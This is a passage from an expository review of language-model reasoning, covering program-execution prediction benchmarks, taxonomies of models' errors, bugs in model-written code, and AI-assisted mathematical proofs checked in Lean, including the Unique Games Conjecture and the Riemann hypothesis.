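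People show content effects too, which is a good reason not to take such an effect as proof that models do not reason at all. Models may make these mistakes because they learn from text in which people make them. Another possible reason is that expecting believable conclusions helps both people and models with ordinary text, where most statements are believable. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* adds that training on human ratings can strengthen biases that the raters share.

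None of this makes a model more reliable. If it approves an insurance claim because an invalid argument has a plausible conclusion, the decision is wrong whether or not a clerk would have made the same mistake. Errors that people share may even be more dangerous, because the person checking the model's work is likely to miss them too.

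## Tests of predicting what a program does

Familiar wording can mislead a model about a program, just as it can about a syllogism. For example, one short Python function replaces the vowels in a piece of text (a becomes i, i becomes o, o becomes u and e becomes a) while the text contains an "a" or "A". Given "biec", it returns "biec" unchanged because there is no "a" to start the loop. Someone who went by the look of the code would start replacing vowels anyway.

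Predicting a program's output without running it is a good test of inference, because every step of a run follows from the program's state (the current values of its variables) and the exact rule for the next line. Researchers can get the right answer by running the program on a computer, which can also record the state after every line. Nobody has to write the answers by hand, so these tests avoid the wrong formulas that spoiled FOLIO. Researchers can also lengthen the chain of steps without lengthening the text, because a three-line loop can run for a thousand steps.

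### Short programs

*CRUXEval* (2024) introduced what became the standard test. It has 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long, and two tasks. In output prediction, the model gets a function and an input and must give the output. In input prediction, it gets the function and an output and must find an input that produces that output. Code Llama 34B, a language model, generated the functions, and the designers removed those that needed complex arithmetic or many steps, as *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) explains. Even so, the best open models of the time got only 44% of the outputs and 47% of the inputs right.

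Scores are now much higher. GPT-4o scored about 90% on output prediction. *CWM* (2025), a paper from Meta, reports that a 32-billion-parameter model of the same name scored 94.3% when it reasoned before answering. In a pilot study for *Codoku* (2026), a coding agent based on the Chinese model GLM 5.2 solved all 1,600 tasks, each within five minutes. But an agent can run the code, so its score is not evidence that the model can predict what code does.

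CRUXEval no longer distinguishes between strong models, and later tests are harder. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) extends output prediction to longer runs and to the program's state partway through. Other tests use unusual inputs or change the rules of the programming language. Most tests still use isolated functions or snippets rather than whole software projects, according to *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026).

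### Explaining code and running it

Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *CODEREASONER*, read the reasoning behind 50 randomly chosen wrong answers that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave on CRUXEval. In 47 of them, the model interpreted the code correctly but made a mistake while simulating the run. The vowel function was one of these. The model described the replacement table and the loop condition accurately, then stated that "biec" contains an "a" and answered "boic". Its replacement was also wrong, because the table turns e into a, which would give "boac".

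This fits the claim that models are better at transformation than at inference, since describing a function in English is a kind of translation, while simulating it takes a chain of inferences. But the vowel example may exaggerate the difference. Language models read tokens instead of letters, which may make it harder for them to check a meaningless word for an "a".

Some failures also occurred because a model hadn't learned a rule. One function adds the contents of its input to the list [1, 2, 3]. If the input is the word "naSmmo", Python adds each of its six letters as a separate item. An untrained 7B model explained the function correctly but added the whole word as a single item. It apparently hadn't learned that Python treats a word as a sequence of letters here. The count of 47 doesn't separate such gaps from careless application of a learned rule.

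Training on how programs run removed most of the failures. Tang and colleagues generated thousands of short programs that use Python's built-in operations and had a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, write out how each one runs. They trained a 7B coding model to imitate this reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. Its score on CRUXEval's output task rose from 61% to 86%, and a 14B model's rose from 80% to 91%. The 7B model reached only 75% with imitation alone and 66% with reinforcement learning alone.

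On REval, a more detailed test, the trained 14B model correctly predicted a program's final output 91% of the time, but correctly predicted which line would run after a given line only 61% of the time. GPT-4o scored 85% and 65%. This is surprising because a programmer who had traced the whole run would normally find the second question easier. The form of the question may partly explain the gap, since a line inside a loop can be followed by different lines on different passes. The models may also sometimes reach the right output without working out every step the program takes.

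### Nine kinds of error

*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar analysis of four reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and one from OpenAI. The OpenAI model appears as o4-mini in the description of the method but as GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini beside some results. It is probably o4-mini, because the researchers chose only reasoning models.

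Researchers tested how well four models could predict what 427 Python programs from two collections of programming problems would do. For each program, they chose five regular inputs, five edge cases (such as empty lists and very large numbers) and two invalid inputs (such as a word where the program needs a number). On invalid inputs, the model had to recognize that the program would fail. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the collection and the type of input. Across all four models, about 6% of answers were wrong for regular inputs and 11% for edge cases.

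The researchers then read the reasoning behind the wrong answers and sorted the errors into nine types. These are the totals for regular and edge-case inputs:

| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 | Calculating 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 |
| Indexing | 127 | Treating two neighbouring items in a sequence as the same item |
| Misreporting the result | 116 | Working out "aaayyyaba", then answering "aaayyyaab" |
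| Skipping statements | 113 | Leaving out updates to a value inside a loop |
| Failing to check a fact | 99 | Taking 2,639 for a prime number, though it is 7 × 13 × 29 |
| Misreading the input | 97 | Getting the length of the input wrong |
| Control flow | 89 | Judging two different characters to be equal in an "if" condition |
| Misjudging a built-in function | 55 | Giving the wrong result for a standard hash function |
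| Hallucination | 34 | Making up large numbers instead of calculating them |

One of the indexing errors shows how a familiar pattern can make a rule easy to miss. In Python, range(11, 0, -1) counts down from 11 to 1, stopping before 0. One program's loop used range(-11, 0, -1) instead. A descending range includes only numbers greater than the stopping value, and −11 is already less than 0, so the range is empty and the loop never runs.

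Claude Sonnet 4 listed the integers from −11 up to −1 and ran the loop for each. Those values would be right for a step of +1. The model seems to have filled in the numbers between the two ends, which works for almost any range that a programmer would write on purpose. The mistake could equally count as a control-flow error, because the model ran a loop that it should have skipped. Even together, indexing and control-flow errors are less than a third as common as computation errors.

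### Logic or bookkeeping?

Most of the reasoning models' failures look like bookkeeping errors. The models usually followed the right branches and loops but added, counted or copied something wrongly. The programs that models got wrong also had simpler control flow on average. Their cyclomatic complexity, which roughly counts the independent routes through a program, averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the programs that models got right. One would expect the opposite if branches and loops were the main difficulty.

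The totals don't show that models are worse at arithmetic than at control flow, because a program run usually contains many more assignments and calculations than decisions about where to go next, and so more chances for computation errors. Comparing the two would require the error rate for each kind of step, but Abdollahi and colleagues report only the number of errors. Some of the edge cases also required unusually heavy arithmetic, such as converting a huge number to binary.

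Bookkeeping is also a kind of inference. The sum 2 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 8 follows from the rules of arithmetic as strictly as a conclusion follows by modus ponens. The distinction between bookkeeping and other inference matters mainly for how to fix errors, since a calculator can do the sums but can't be used to work out which sums the program requires.

The researchers tested this remedy on 439 of the computation errors. They found the first miscalculation in each chain of thought and redid the calculation with a line of Python. Then they gave the model its reasoning up to that point, with the correct value, and had it continue. This corrected about 58% of the answers. That is an optimistic estimate of how much a calculator would help, because people had located each mistake and chosen the right calculation. A model working alone would have to detect that something was wrong, or use the calculator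 for every calculation.

Even with the mistake corrected, the models got about 41% of these problems wrong, sometimes because they ignored the correct value and sometimes because they made a new mistake later. They had failed on only about 8% of all problems with regular and edge-case inputs, so errors are concentrated in certain problems rather than spread randomly.

### When plus means minus

A model that correctly predicts what an ordinary Python program does may be relying on the Python code in its training data. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow rules they are given. They put the rules of a programming language in the prompt and then changed them. Their test, PLSemanticsBench, uses a very small version of C, and its rules cover everything a program in that language can do. For example,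 the rule for "+" replaces two numbers joined by "+" with their sum.

In one altered version of the language, pairs of symbols exchange meanings. "+" subtracts and "-" adds, "<" means "greater than", and "and" trades places with "or". Consider this program:

- i = 1;
- while (i < 3) { i = (i + 1); }

Under the ordinary rules, the loop runs twice and i ends at 3. Under the swapped rules, the loop runs only while i is greater than 3, so it never starts and i stays at 1. Another altered version replaces the usual operators and keywords with symbols from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script. The model then has to look up every symbol but has no old meanings to override.

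Thimmaiah and colleagues first checked that the models could read the formal notation. Given a rule, a model had to choose the matching English description from five, or given a description, choose the matching rule. Most of the 11 models were nearly perfect, even with the altered rules, so they could translate single rules between the notation and English.

Applying the rules was another matter. The table shows how often six of the models gave the correct final value of every variable in short programs that people had written:

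| Model | No rules in prompt | Ordinary rules | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, written steps | 68% | 65% | 3% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84% | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| QwQ 32B | 93% | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 99% | 98% | 100% |

The first three models did far worse when the symbols swapped meanings, as one would expect if they had mostly kept using the ordinary meanings. They did much better with new symbols, so an unfamiliar language was not the main problem. Neither change made much difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which performed on these programs as a system that had grasped the rules should.

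Some models' scores depended heavily on the notation used for the rules. The scores above come from a notation that splits each calculation into very small steps. A second notation, called K, uses fewer, larger steps. When the symbols had swapped meanings, QwQ scored 7% in the first notation and 71% in K, while o3-mini scored 63% and 41%. The programs and the meanings of the symbols were the same in both notations. QwQ could evidently override the ordinary meaning of "+", but whether it did so depended on the notation.

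### Longer and more tangled programs

Gemini's success did not extend to complex programs. The next table gives its scores on three sets of about 165 programs each. Where the scores differed between the two notations, the table shows both, with the K score first. The lengths are medians.

| Source of programs | Lines | Steps in a run | Ordinary rules | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
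| People | 19 | 20 | 100%, 99% | 97%, 98% | 94%, 100% |
| Translation by a language model | 106 | 180 | 94% | 85%, 87% | 91%, 93% |
| Random generation | 794 | 190 | 69% | 26%, 39% | 49%, 47% |

GPT-5-mini did worse on the randomly generated programs, scoring 51% and 55% with ordinary rules and 14% and 17% with swapped meanings. These programs come from a fuzzer, a tool that tests compilers by generating strange but valid code. They contain conditions and loops nested more deeply than a programmer would normally write.

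Retrieval is probably part of what makes the random programs hard for Gemini. The number of steps can't explain its low scores, because the translated programs run for almost as many steps and Gemini solved most of them, even with the swapped meanings. But the random programs are over seven times as long, and their variables depend on one another in far more complicated ways. To simulate a run, the model must keep finding the right line and the latest value of each variable in a long, confusing text.

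Changing the meanings of symbols also did more harm on complex programs. Swapping the symbols lowered Gemini's score by at most three percentage points on the short programs but by 30 or 43 on the random ones. New symbols, which have no old meanings, still lowered it by 20 or 22 points on the same random programs, so a large part of the loss from swapping may come from looking up more symbols rather than from the pull of the old meanings. The comparison is imperfect because the new symbols take more tokens and roughly double the length of the programs.

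Thimmaiah and colleagues also asked the models for complete traces of the short programs. Each trace had to list every rule the run used, in order, along with the changing values of the variables. Seven of the 11 models never produced a fully correct trace. Gemini had the best score, 35%.

A low score on traces doesn't mean that the model guessed its other answers. GPT-5-mini got nearly every final state right under the ordinary rules but at most 20% of the traces. A person can work out 2 + 3 × 4 without being able to cite the rule for each step from a numbered list. A single wrong number also makes the whole trace count as wrong. Gemini's trace score was no lower with swapped meanings (35%) than with ordinary ones (32%), so its difficulty was apparently in writing long, exact records, not in setting aside the symbols' old meanings.

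All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, did well on disguised planning problems, but the disguise didn't give familiar words the wrong meanings, the change that caused the most trouble here.

### Finding the broken rule

Perhaps models fail at these tasks because they have to keep track of so many values. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) introduces PrEx, a test with much shorter answers. The model sees the same rules and must say whether a program runs successfully or breaks a rule, and if so, which one. The test uses 491 working programs from PLSemanticsBench and five faulty copies of each. For instance, one copy divides by zero, and another has a "break" (an instruction to leave a loop) outside any loop. Random guessing would score about 18%.

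They tested only open models with up to 32 billion parameters. These are results for short programs, with the rules in the small-step notation:

| Model | Ordinary rules | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 98% | 71% | 88% |
| Ministral 3 14B, written steps | 99% | 78% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, written steps | 97% | 78% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, written steps | 71% | 46% | 26% |

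Changing the rules still affected accuracy when the answers were shorter. DeepSeek-Qwen kept much more of its accuracy than on PLSemanticsBench, where it scored 3% with swapped meanings. But a model can detect many of these errors with little or no simulation. To notice a "break" outside a loop, for example, it only has to find the "break" and see that no loop surrounds it.

Across all the models, the median drop in accuracy was 32 percentage points for new symbols and 19 for swapped meanings, whereas swapped meanings usually did more harm in PLSemanticsBench. The test's design probably explains much of this difference. Swapping leaves words such as "while", "break" and "continue" alone, so a model can still spot a misplaced "break" in the usual way. The new symbols replace those words too, and accuracy fell most on these errors. However, models found division by zero less often under the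 swapped rules than under the standard ones. Swapping makes "/" multiply and "*" divide, so 5 / 0 is harmless and 5 * 0 is an error.

The two strongest models in the table still did worse when familiar symbols had swapped meanings than when the symbols were new. They could apparently learn new symbols from the prompt fairly well.

On more complex programs, every reasonably capable model lost accuracy. DeepSeek-Qwen fell to 90% on the random programs with ordinary rules and to 57% with either change. The most common mistake on short programs was to say that a faulty program would run. Some other mistakes were clerical. Given a five-line program that takes a remainder after dividing by zero, DeepSeek-Qwen correctly explained the error but cited Rule 24 instead of Rule 23. The researchers counted this as a failure, which is fair in a test of exactness but means the score slightly understates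 the model's understanding.

### Running a program forwards and backwards

A programmer who understands a program can say what it will do with a given input and how to change the input to make it do something else. In *The Path Not Taken*, Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026) tested language models on both abilities, using the same programs. In the forward task, the model must list exactly which lines run for a given input. In the backward task, it must change the input so that the program reaches a particular branch it had not reached before.

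Their benchmark, DexBench, has 445 such pairs, which they gave to 13 models. The programs come from CRUXEval, HumanEval and PythonSaga, and PythonSaga's are the most complex. The table shows first-attempt scores for Claude Sonnet 4, which did best overall, and GPT-5 mini. The last column is the product of the forward and backward scores, which is the share of programs on which a model would do both tasks correctly if success at one were independent of success at the other.

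| Model and programs | Forward | Backward | Both correct | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, CRUXEval | 91.9% | 94.3% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, HumanEval | 83.0% | 84.0% | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, PythonSaga | 59.6% | 91.5% | 55.3% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, CRUXEval | 89.9% | 81.2% | 73.8% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5 mini, HumanEval | 79.0% | 77.0% | 59.0% | 60.8% |
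| GPT-5 mini, PythonSaga | 36.2% | 83.0% | 29.8% | 30.0% |

Hasanov and colleagues argue that the joint score measures whether a model has a consistent, causal understanding of a program. But for these two models it is almost exactly the product of the separate scores. If a model understood some programs and not others, it should tend to get both tasks right on the programs it understood, and the joint score should be clearly higher than the product. The models may fail the two tasks for different reasons. A random slip that omits one line makes a forward answer wrong, whereas any input that reaches the branch counts as a correct backward answer. This would also explain why the forward scores fell so much further on PythonSaga.

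Claude Sonnet 4 also sometimes predicted the right lines but gave a wrong input because it confused two similar Python functions. For example, it mixed up splitlines(), which divides text only at line endings, and split(), which also divides it at spaces. Abdollahi and colleagues had found that the same model made a mistake with split().

The smallest models, with under 10 billion parameters, scored close to zero on the forward task but solved some of the backward problems. They could sometimes find an input that changed a program's path without being able to identify the path itself. Guessing can be enough to find such an input. For example, if a branch begins with "if the list is empty", an empty list is an obvious input to try.

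### Training on recorded runs

Most code on the internet comes without a record of what happens when it runs, so a model trained on it gets few examples of how each line changes the variables. Meta's researchers therefore trained CWM on recorded runs of more than 120 million Python functions, including the values of the variables before and after each line.

In an experiment with smaller models of 8 billion parameters, adding recorded program runs to the training data raised accuracy on CRUXEval's output task from 44.6% to 73.9%. Accuracy on the input task rose only from 45.8% to 51.5%. These results are good evidence that much of the earlier weakness came from missing training data.

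The full-sized CWM can write a trace in the same format as its training data. On CRUXEval, about 97% of the intermediate states in its traces were exactly right, as were about 97% of the lines it predicted would run next. The final output was right 88% of the time. When it reasoned in ordinary English instead, it reached its best score of 94.3%, but used more than twice as many tokens. Without any written steps, it scored 67%, so even after training on traces, it depended heavily on writing the steps down.

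The smaller models got better at predicting execution but not at fixing real software. Their score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing bugs in existing projects, was 18.6% without the recorded runs and 18.4% with them. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* cites this result as a reason to measure the two abilities separately.

Tracing a program can't settle some questions about it. For example, a loop that subtracts 2 from a whole number until it reaches exactly 0 stops if the number is 10 but runs forever if the number is 9. Someone could trace the second run for any length of time without showing that it never ends. To show that, they have to notice that subtracting 2 from an odd number always leaves an odd number, and 0 is even.

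Meta's researchers tested whether models could tell if a program always stops, using 230 small programs, half of which stop on every input. A model that answered that a program could run forever had to name an input that would cause this. Answering "it always stops" every time would score 50%. CWM, which was trained on recorded program runs, scored 37% when it answered immediately and 94% when it reasoned first. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which lacked that training, also scored 94% with reasoning. So these models could do more than imitate an interpreter line by line, at least on small programs, and they didn't need CWM's extra training to do it. No method can decide for every possible program whether it stops, and the researchers warn that real software is much larger and contains far fewer endless loops.

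A model can also predict a program's output well without simulating the run. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model trained to predict the results of machine-learning experiments from their code. Such an experiment may involve billions of calculations, so no language model could write them all out. On 1,700 new programs, the trained model's predictions matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model without this training. Copying the result of the most similar program in the training data matched the real output 28% of the time and came within 5% of the experiment's main score in over half of cases. Good predictions here depend largely on knowing how similar experiments turned out, which is closer to retrieval than to inference.

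## Records of real work in software and mathematics

Controlled tests use small problems whose answers are already known. In real work, a new function may have to work with thousands of lines of code that other people wrote, and an open problem in mathematics has no known solution. Records of such work show what models can do with much harder problems, but they often leave out how many attempts failed and how much people helped.

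### Defects in code that models write

Software researchers usually classify bugs by how they appear in the code. Tambon and colleagues, for example, examined 333 bugs in code from three early models, CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex. Their categories include misinterpretations, missing corner cases, hallucinated objects and wrong attributes, according to *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), a comparison of human and AI code. The comparison also cites a study of the mistaken assumptions GPT-4o makes when writing programs.

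Another way to sort these defects is by the ability that would have prevented them. The sorting below is this reference's own:

| Ability that failed | Reported defects | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Hallucinated objects, wrong attributes | The code uses a function or property that does not exist |
| Transformation | Misinterpretations, mistaken assumptions | The code does something other than what the user asked for |
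| Inference | Missing corner cases | The code works for ordinary inputs but gives a wrong result for others |

Failed retrieval is probably not the main problem. Dou and colleagues found that functional bugs, which make a program do the wrong thing, were the most common kind across several benchmarks. A failed retrieval that leads a model to call a nonexistent function would usually stop the program instead. But a functional bug can come from misreading the request or missing a case, and the study doesn't show which is more common.

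Here is an invented example of a missed case. A hospital asks a model for a function that prevents two bookings of an operating theatre from overlapping. The model's function refuses a new booking if its start or its end falls inside an existing one. Suppose there is already a booking from 10:00 to 11:00:

- A new booking from 10:30 to 11:30 starts inside the existing one, so the function refuses it.
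- A new booking from 9:30 to 10:30 ends inside the existing one, so the function refuses it.
- A new booking from 9:00 to 12:00 neither starts nor ends inside the existing one, so the function accepts it, although the theatre is in use from 10:00 to 11:00.

The model interpreted the request correctly, and everything the function uses exists, but it failed to work out every way in which two bookings can overlap. The easiest way to do that is to start with when they don't overlap, which is exactly when the new one ends by the time the old one starts, or the old one ends by the time the new one starts. By De Morgan's law, they overlap exactly when the new one ends after the old one starts *and* the old one ends after the new one starts. For the third booking, 12:00 is after 10:00 and 11:00 is after 9:00, so they overlap.

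The mistake can also cause errors elsewhere, because other parts of the program may rely on the invariant that no two bookings overlap (an invariant is a condition that should always hold). For example, a function that looks up who has the theatre at 10:30 might stop at the first booking it finds and never show the second surgeon. Tests with only the first two bookings would not reveal any of this.

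It's hard to tell from a bug alone how the model produced it. The correct condition for overlapping bookings is well known, so a model might recall it, or recall a common faulty version. Jesse and colleagues found that models reproduce simple one-line bugs, and that these bugs can be as statistically natural as their fixes. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) adds that many bugs fit several categories, and that the results of different studies are hard to compare because their tasks, prompts and settings vary.

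Comparisons with human programmers also leave the question about inference open. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) compared models' and humans' Python solutions to introductory, interview and competition problems. The models' code had fewer bugs overall, and those bugs would take less effort to fix. But the models' solutions to competition problems sometimes had structural faults that the human solutions did not.

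The study counted bugs with SonarQube, a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. It can find a variable that is never used, but it has no information that an operating theatre can hold only one operation at a time, so it would probably report no bug in the booking function. A low count from SonarQube is therefore weak evidence that a model has considered every case.

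*An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) looks for bugs in real software projects. It is often unclear whether a person or a model wrote a given line, so the study examines code that is likely, but not certain, to come from a model. It also cites Fan and colleagues, who found that code from Codex contained many of the mistakes that people make, along with duplicated blocks and irrelevant helper functions.

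### Whole tasks at a research group

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks from its own work. It graded each result as a whole, by hand, against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

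In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. These are mostly failures of judgement, which a test of deduction does not measure. A model can derive many true statements from data without identifying the ones a reader needs to know.

The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This can make them less reliable, because a model that overrates its first attempt is less likely to try again. In mathematics, a proof checker can reject a bad attempt even if the model rates it highly.

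### Formalizing known proofs

When mathematicians formalize a known proof in the proof checker Lean, the program tracks the statements left to prove and the assumptions available for each. A person or model proposes a tactic, a command that simplifies a statement or breaks it into smaller ones. Lean's core, called the kernel, then checks the finished proof.

Formalizing a long proof in Lean takes a lot of inference as well as transformation. Mathematicians leave out steps that other experts can supply, but a Lean proof must include them.

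Two projects in autumn 2026 did this on a very large scale. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed the first proof in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked version. Dozens of AI agents directed by one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026).

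The company Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. According to the company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), dozens of agents directed by its staff finished the job in 24 days. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

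Those errors are good evidence of inference, because a faithful translation of a faulty argument would fail the checker. The agents or the staff must have found a valid replacement for each faulty step. But the models started with a theorem already known to be true and a published plan for proving it, so these projects are weaker evidence that models can find a long proof by themselves.

Like a solver, a proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI and formal mathematics, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress that an accepted proof establishes only that a particular formal statement follows from the declared axioms and definitions.

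### Hundreds of new results at once

A new theorem is better evidence of inference, if it really is new. Jiang, Liang and colleagues mention a study of AI work on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The study has separate counts for contributions that draw on existing literature and for other progress.

The largest collection of new results appeared on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 groups and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most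 results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

Not all the manuscripts had a Lean proof. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, marks those that did and quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the unformalized manuscripts because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

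In 2007, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any quantum operation efficiently if it could consult a suitable classical function. One result in the release is a proof by OpenAI's model that it can. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that most people in the field had believed the opposite. A system that mainly reproduced the prevailing view in its training text would have tended to answer no.

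### The Unique Games Conjecture

The best-known theorem in the release was the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, the player assigns a colour to every point in a network. Each link has a rule that, for any colour at one end, allows exactly one colour at the other. If it is possible to satisfy every rule, the player can easily find a solution by trying each colour at one point and following the rules, which determine the colours of all the connected points.

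That method no longer works if a few of the rules must be broken. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which almost all the rules can be satisfied at once from networks in which hardly any can. "NP-hard" means that a fast method for this problem would give fast methods for a huge range of other problems, and most computer scientists think that is impossible. If the conjecture is true, then for many optimization problems it is NP-hard to find approximations even slightly better than the standard ones.

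No complete proof existed for the model to copy. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when rumours of OpenAI's proof spread in September.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, read OpenAI's paper on the evening of its release. In messages that her husband, Aaronson, published, she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy for a test to detect errors by reading only a few symbols. Moshkovitz said that the model had used neither of the two standard codes, the long code and the short code.

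This counts against the view that models only retrieve. On Kambhampati's account, a model can recombine what it has read, so a new theorem that combined familiar methods in a familiar way would not refute it. A construction that a leading specialist does not recognize is much harder to explain as recombination. The model also had to prove that the construction works, and the proof passed Lean's check.

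Moshkovitz's judgement was an early one, and she found much of the paper unclear and many of its citations irrelevant. She also complained that it didn't explain how it could use earlier work despite known impossibility results. The Lean proof shows that the result is correct, but checking a proof doesn't reveal whether a similar code appears in some obscure paper.

### VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have Lean versions, as Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

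The theorem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both add up the same products, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. The minus signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can calculate a large determinant quickly. The theorem shows that no such shortcut exists for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the table.

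OpenAI's October release had contained a much weaker result on the same subject. One can calculate the permanent of an n-by-n table by writing it as the determinant of a larger table. The model had proved that the size of the larger table must grow at least as fast as n³, improving on the best earlier bound of n². VP ≠ VNP implies that the size must grow faster than any power of n.

### The Riemann hypothesis

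The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed.

In August 2026, a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt a proof. Claude failed, but in the attempt it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line, from 41.6% to 67.2%, as Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a complete proof that he had found with Claude.

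Alpöge contributed a good deal to the approach. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge says that he was trying to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work to the right place to apply them, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline runs from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to the proof on 16 November.

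He also describes one of Claude's ideas. The proof derives from Stepanov's argument about a related version of the hypothesis, and that argument depends on zeros that are repeated many times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested imitating the repetition with a chain of about √X theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For primes up to a million, the chain would have about a thousand lifts.

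The original proof was a Lean library of about 17 million lines, so nobody could have checked it by reading. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed within a day that it was correct. They had to establish four things:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
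- The files compile without errors, as dozens of people reported.
- The theorem that the files prove is exactly that statement. Two independent programs compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it, including two that come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

The first and third conditions guard against a mistranslated theorem, and the fourth guards against a faulty checker. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files. The check also confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and so contains no hidden assumption.

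The theorem needs far less reasoning than the number of lines suggests. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version about 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original's length. It proves the same five theorems and passed the same kinds of checks.

Mathematicians know that the proof is correct but cannot yet explain why the theorem is true. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of several AI systems. Its second version, from 22 November, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but proves none of them outright.

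### How models that fail short problems can prove long theorems

These achievements are surprising given that reasoning models released in the same year failed on elementary logic in ProLong. This may be partly because the models are different, since OpenAI's mathematical results came from a model it had not released, but the way the models work is probably more important.

ProLong gives a model one chance to answer each question, without tools, and counts every mistake. A mathematician working with a model can discard any number of failed attempts and use a proof checker to identify the one that succeeds.

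Dividing a proof into lemmas, which are smaller results that lead to the main one, helps even more. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps, and a model gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors. It will complete the whole proof about once in 23,000 attempts. Now suppose the proof consists of 100 lemmas with ten steps each, and a program checks each lemma before the model starts the next. Each attempt at a lemma succeeds about 90% of the time, so the model needs about 111 attempts, or around 1,100 steps, to prove them all. Restarting the whole proof after each failed attempt would take about 23 million steps.

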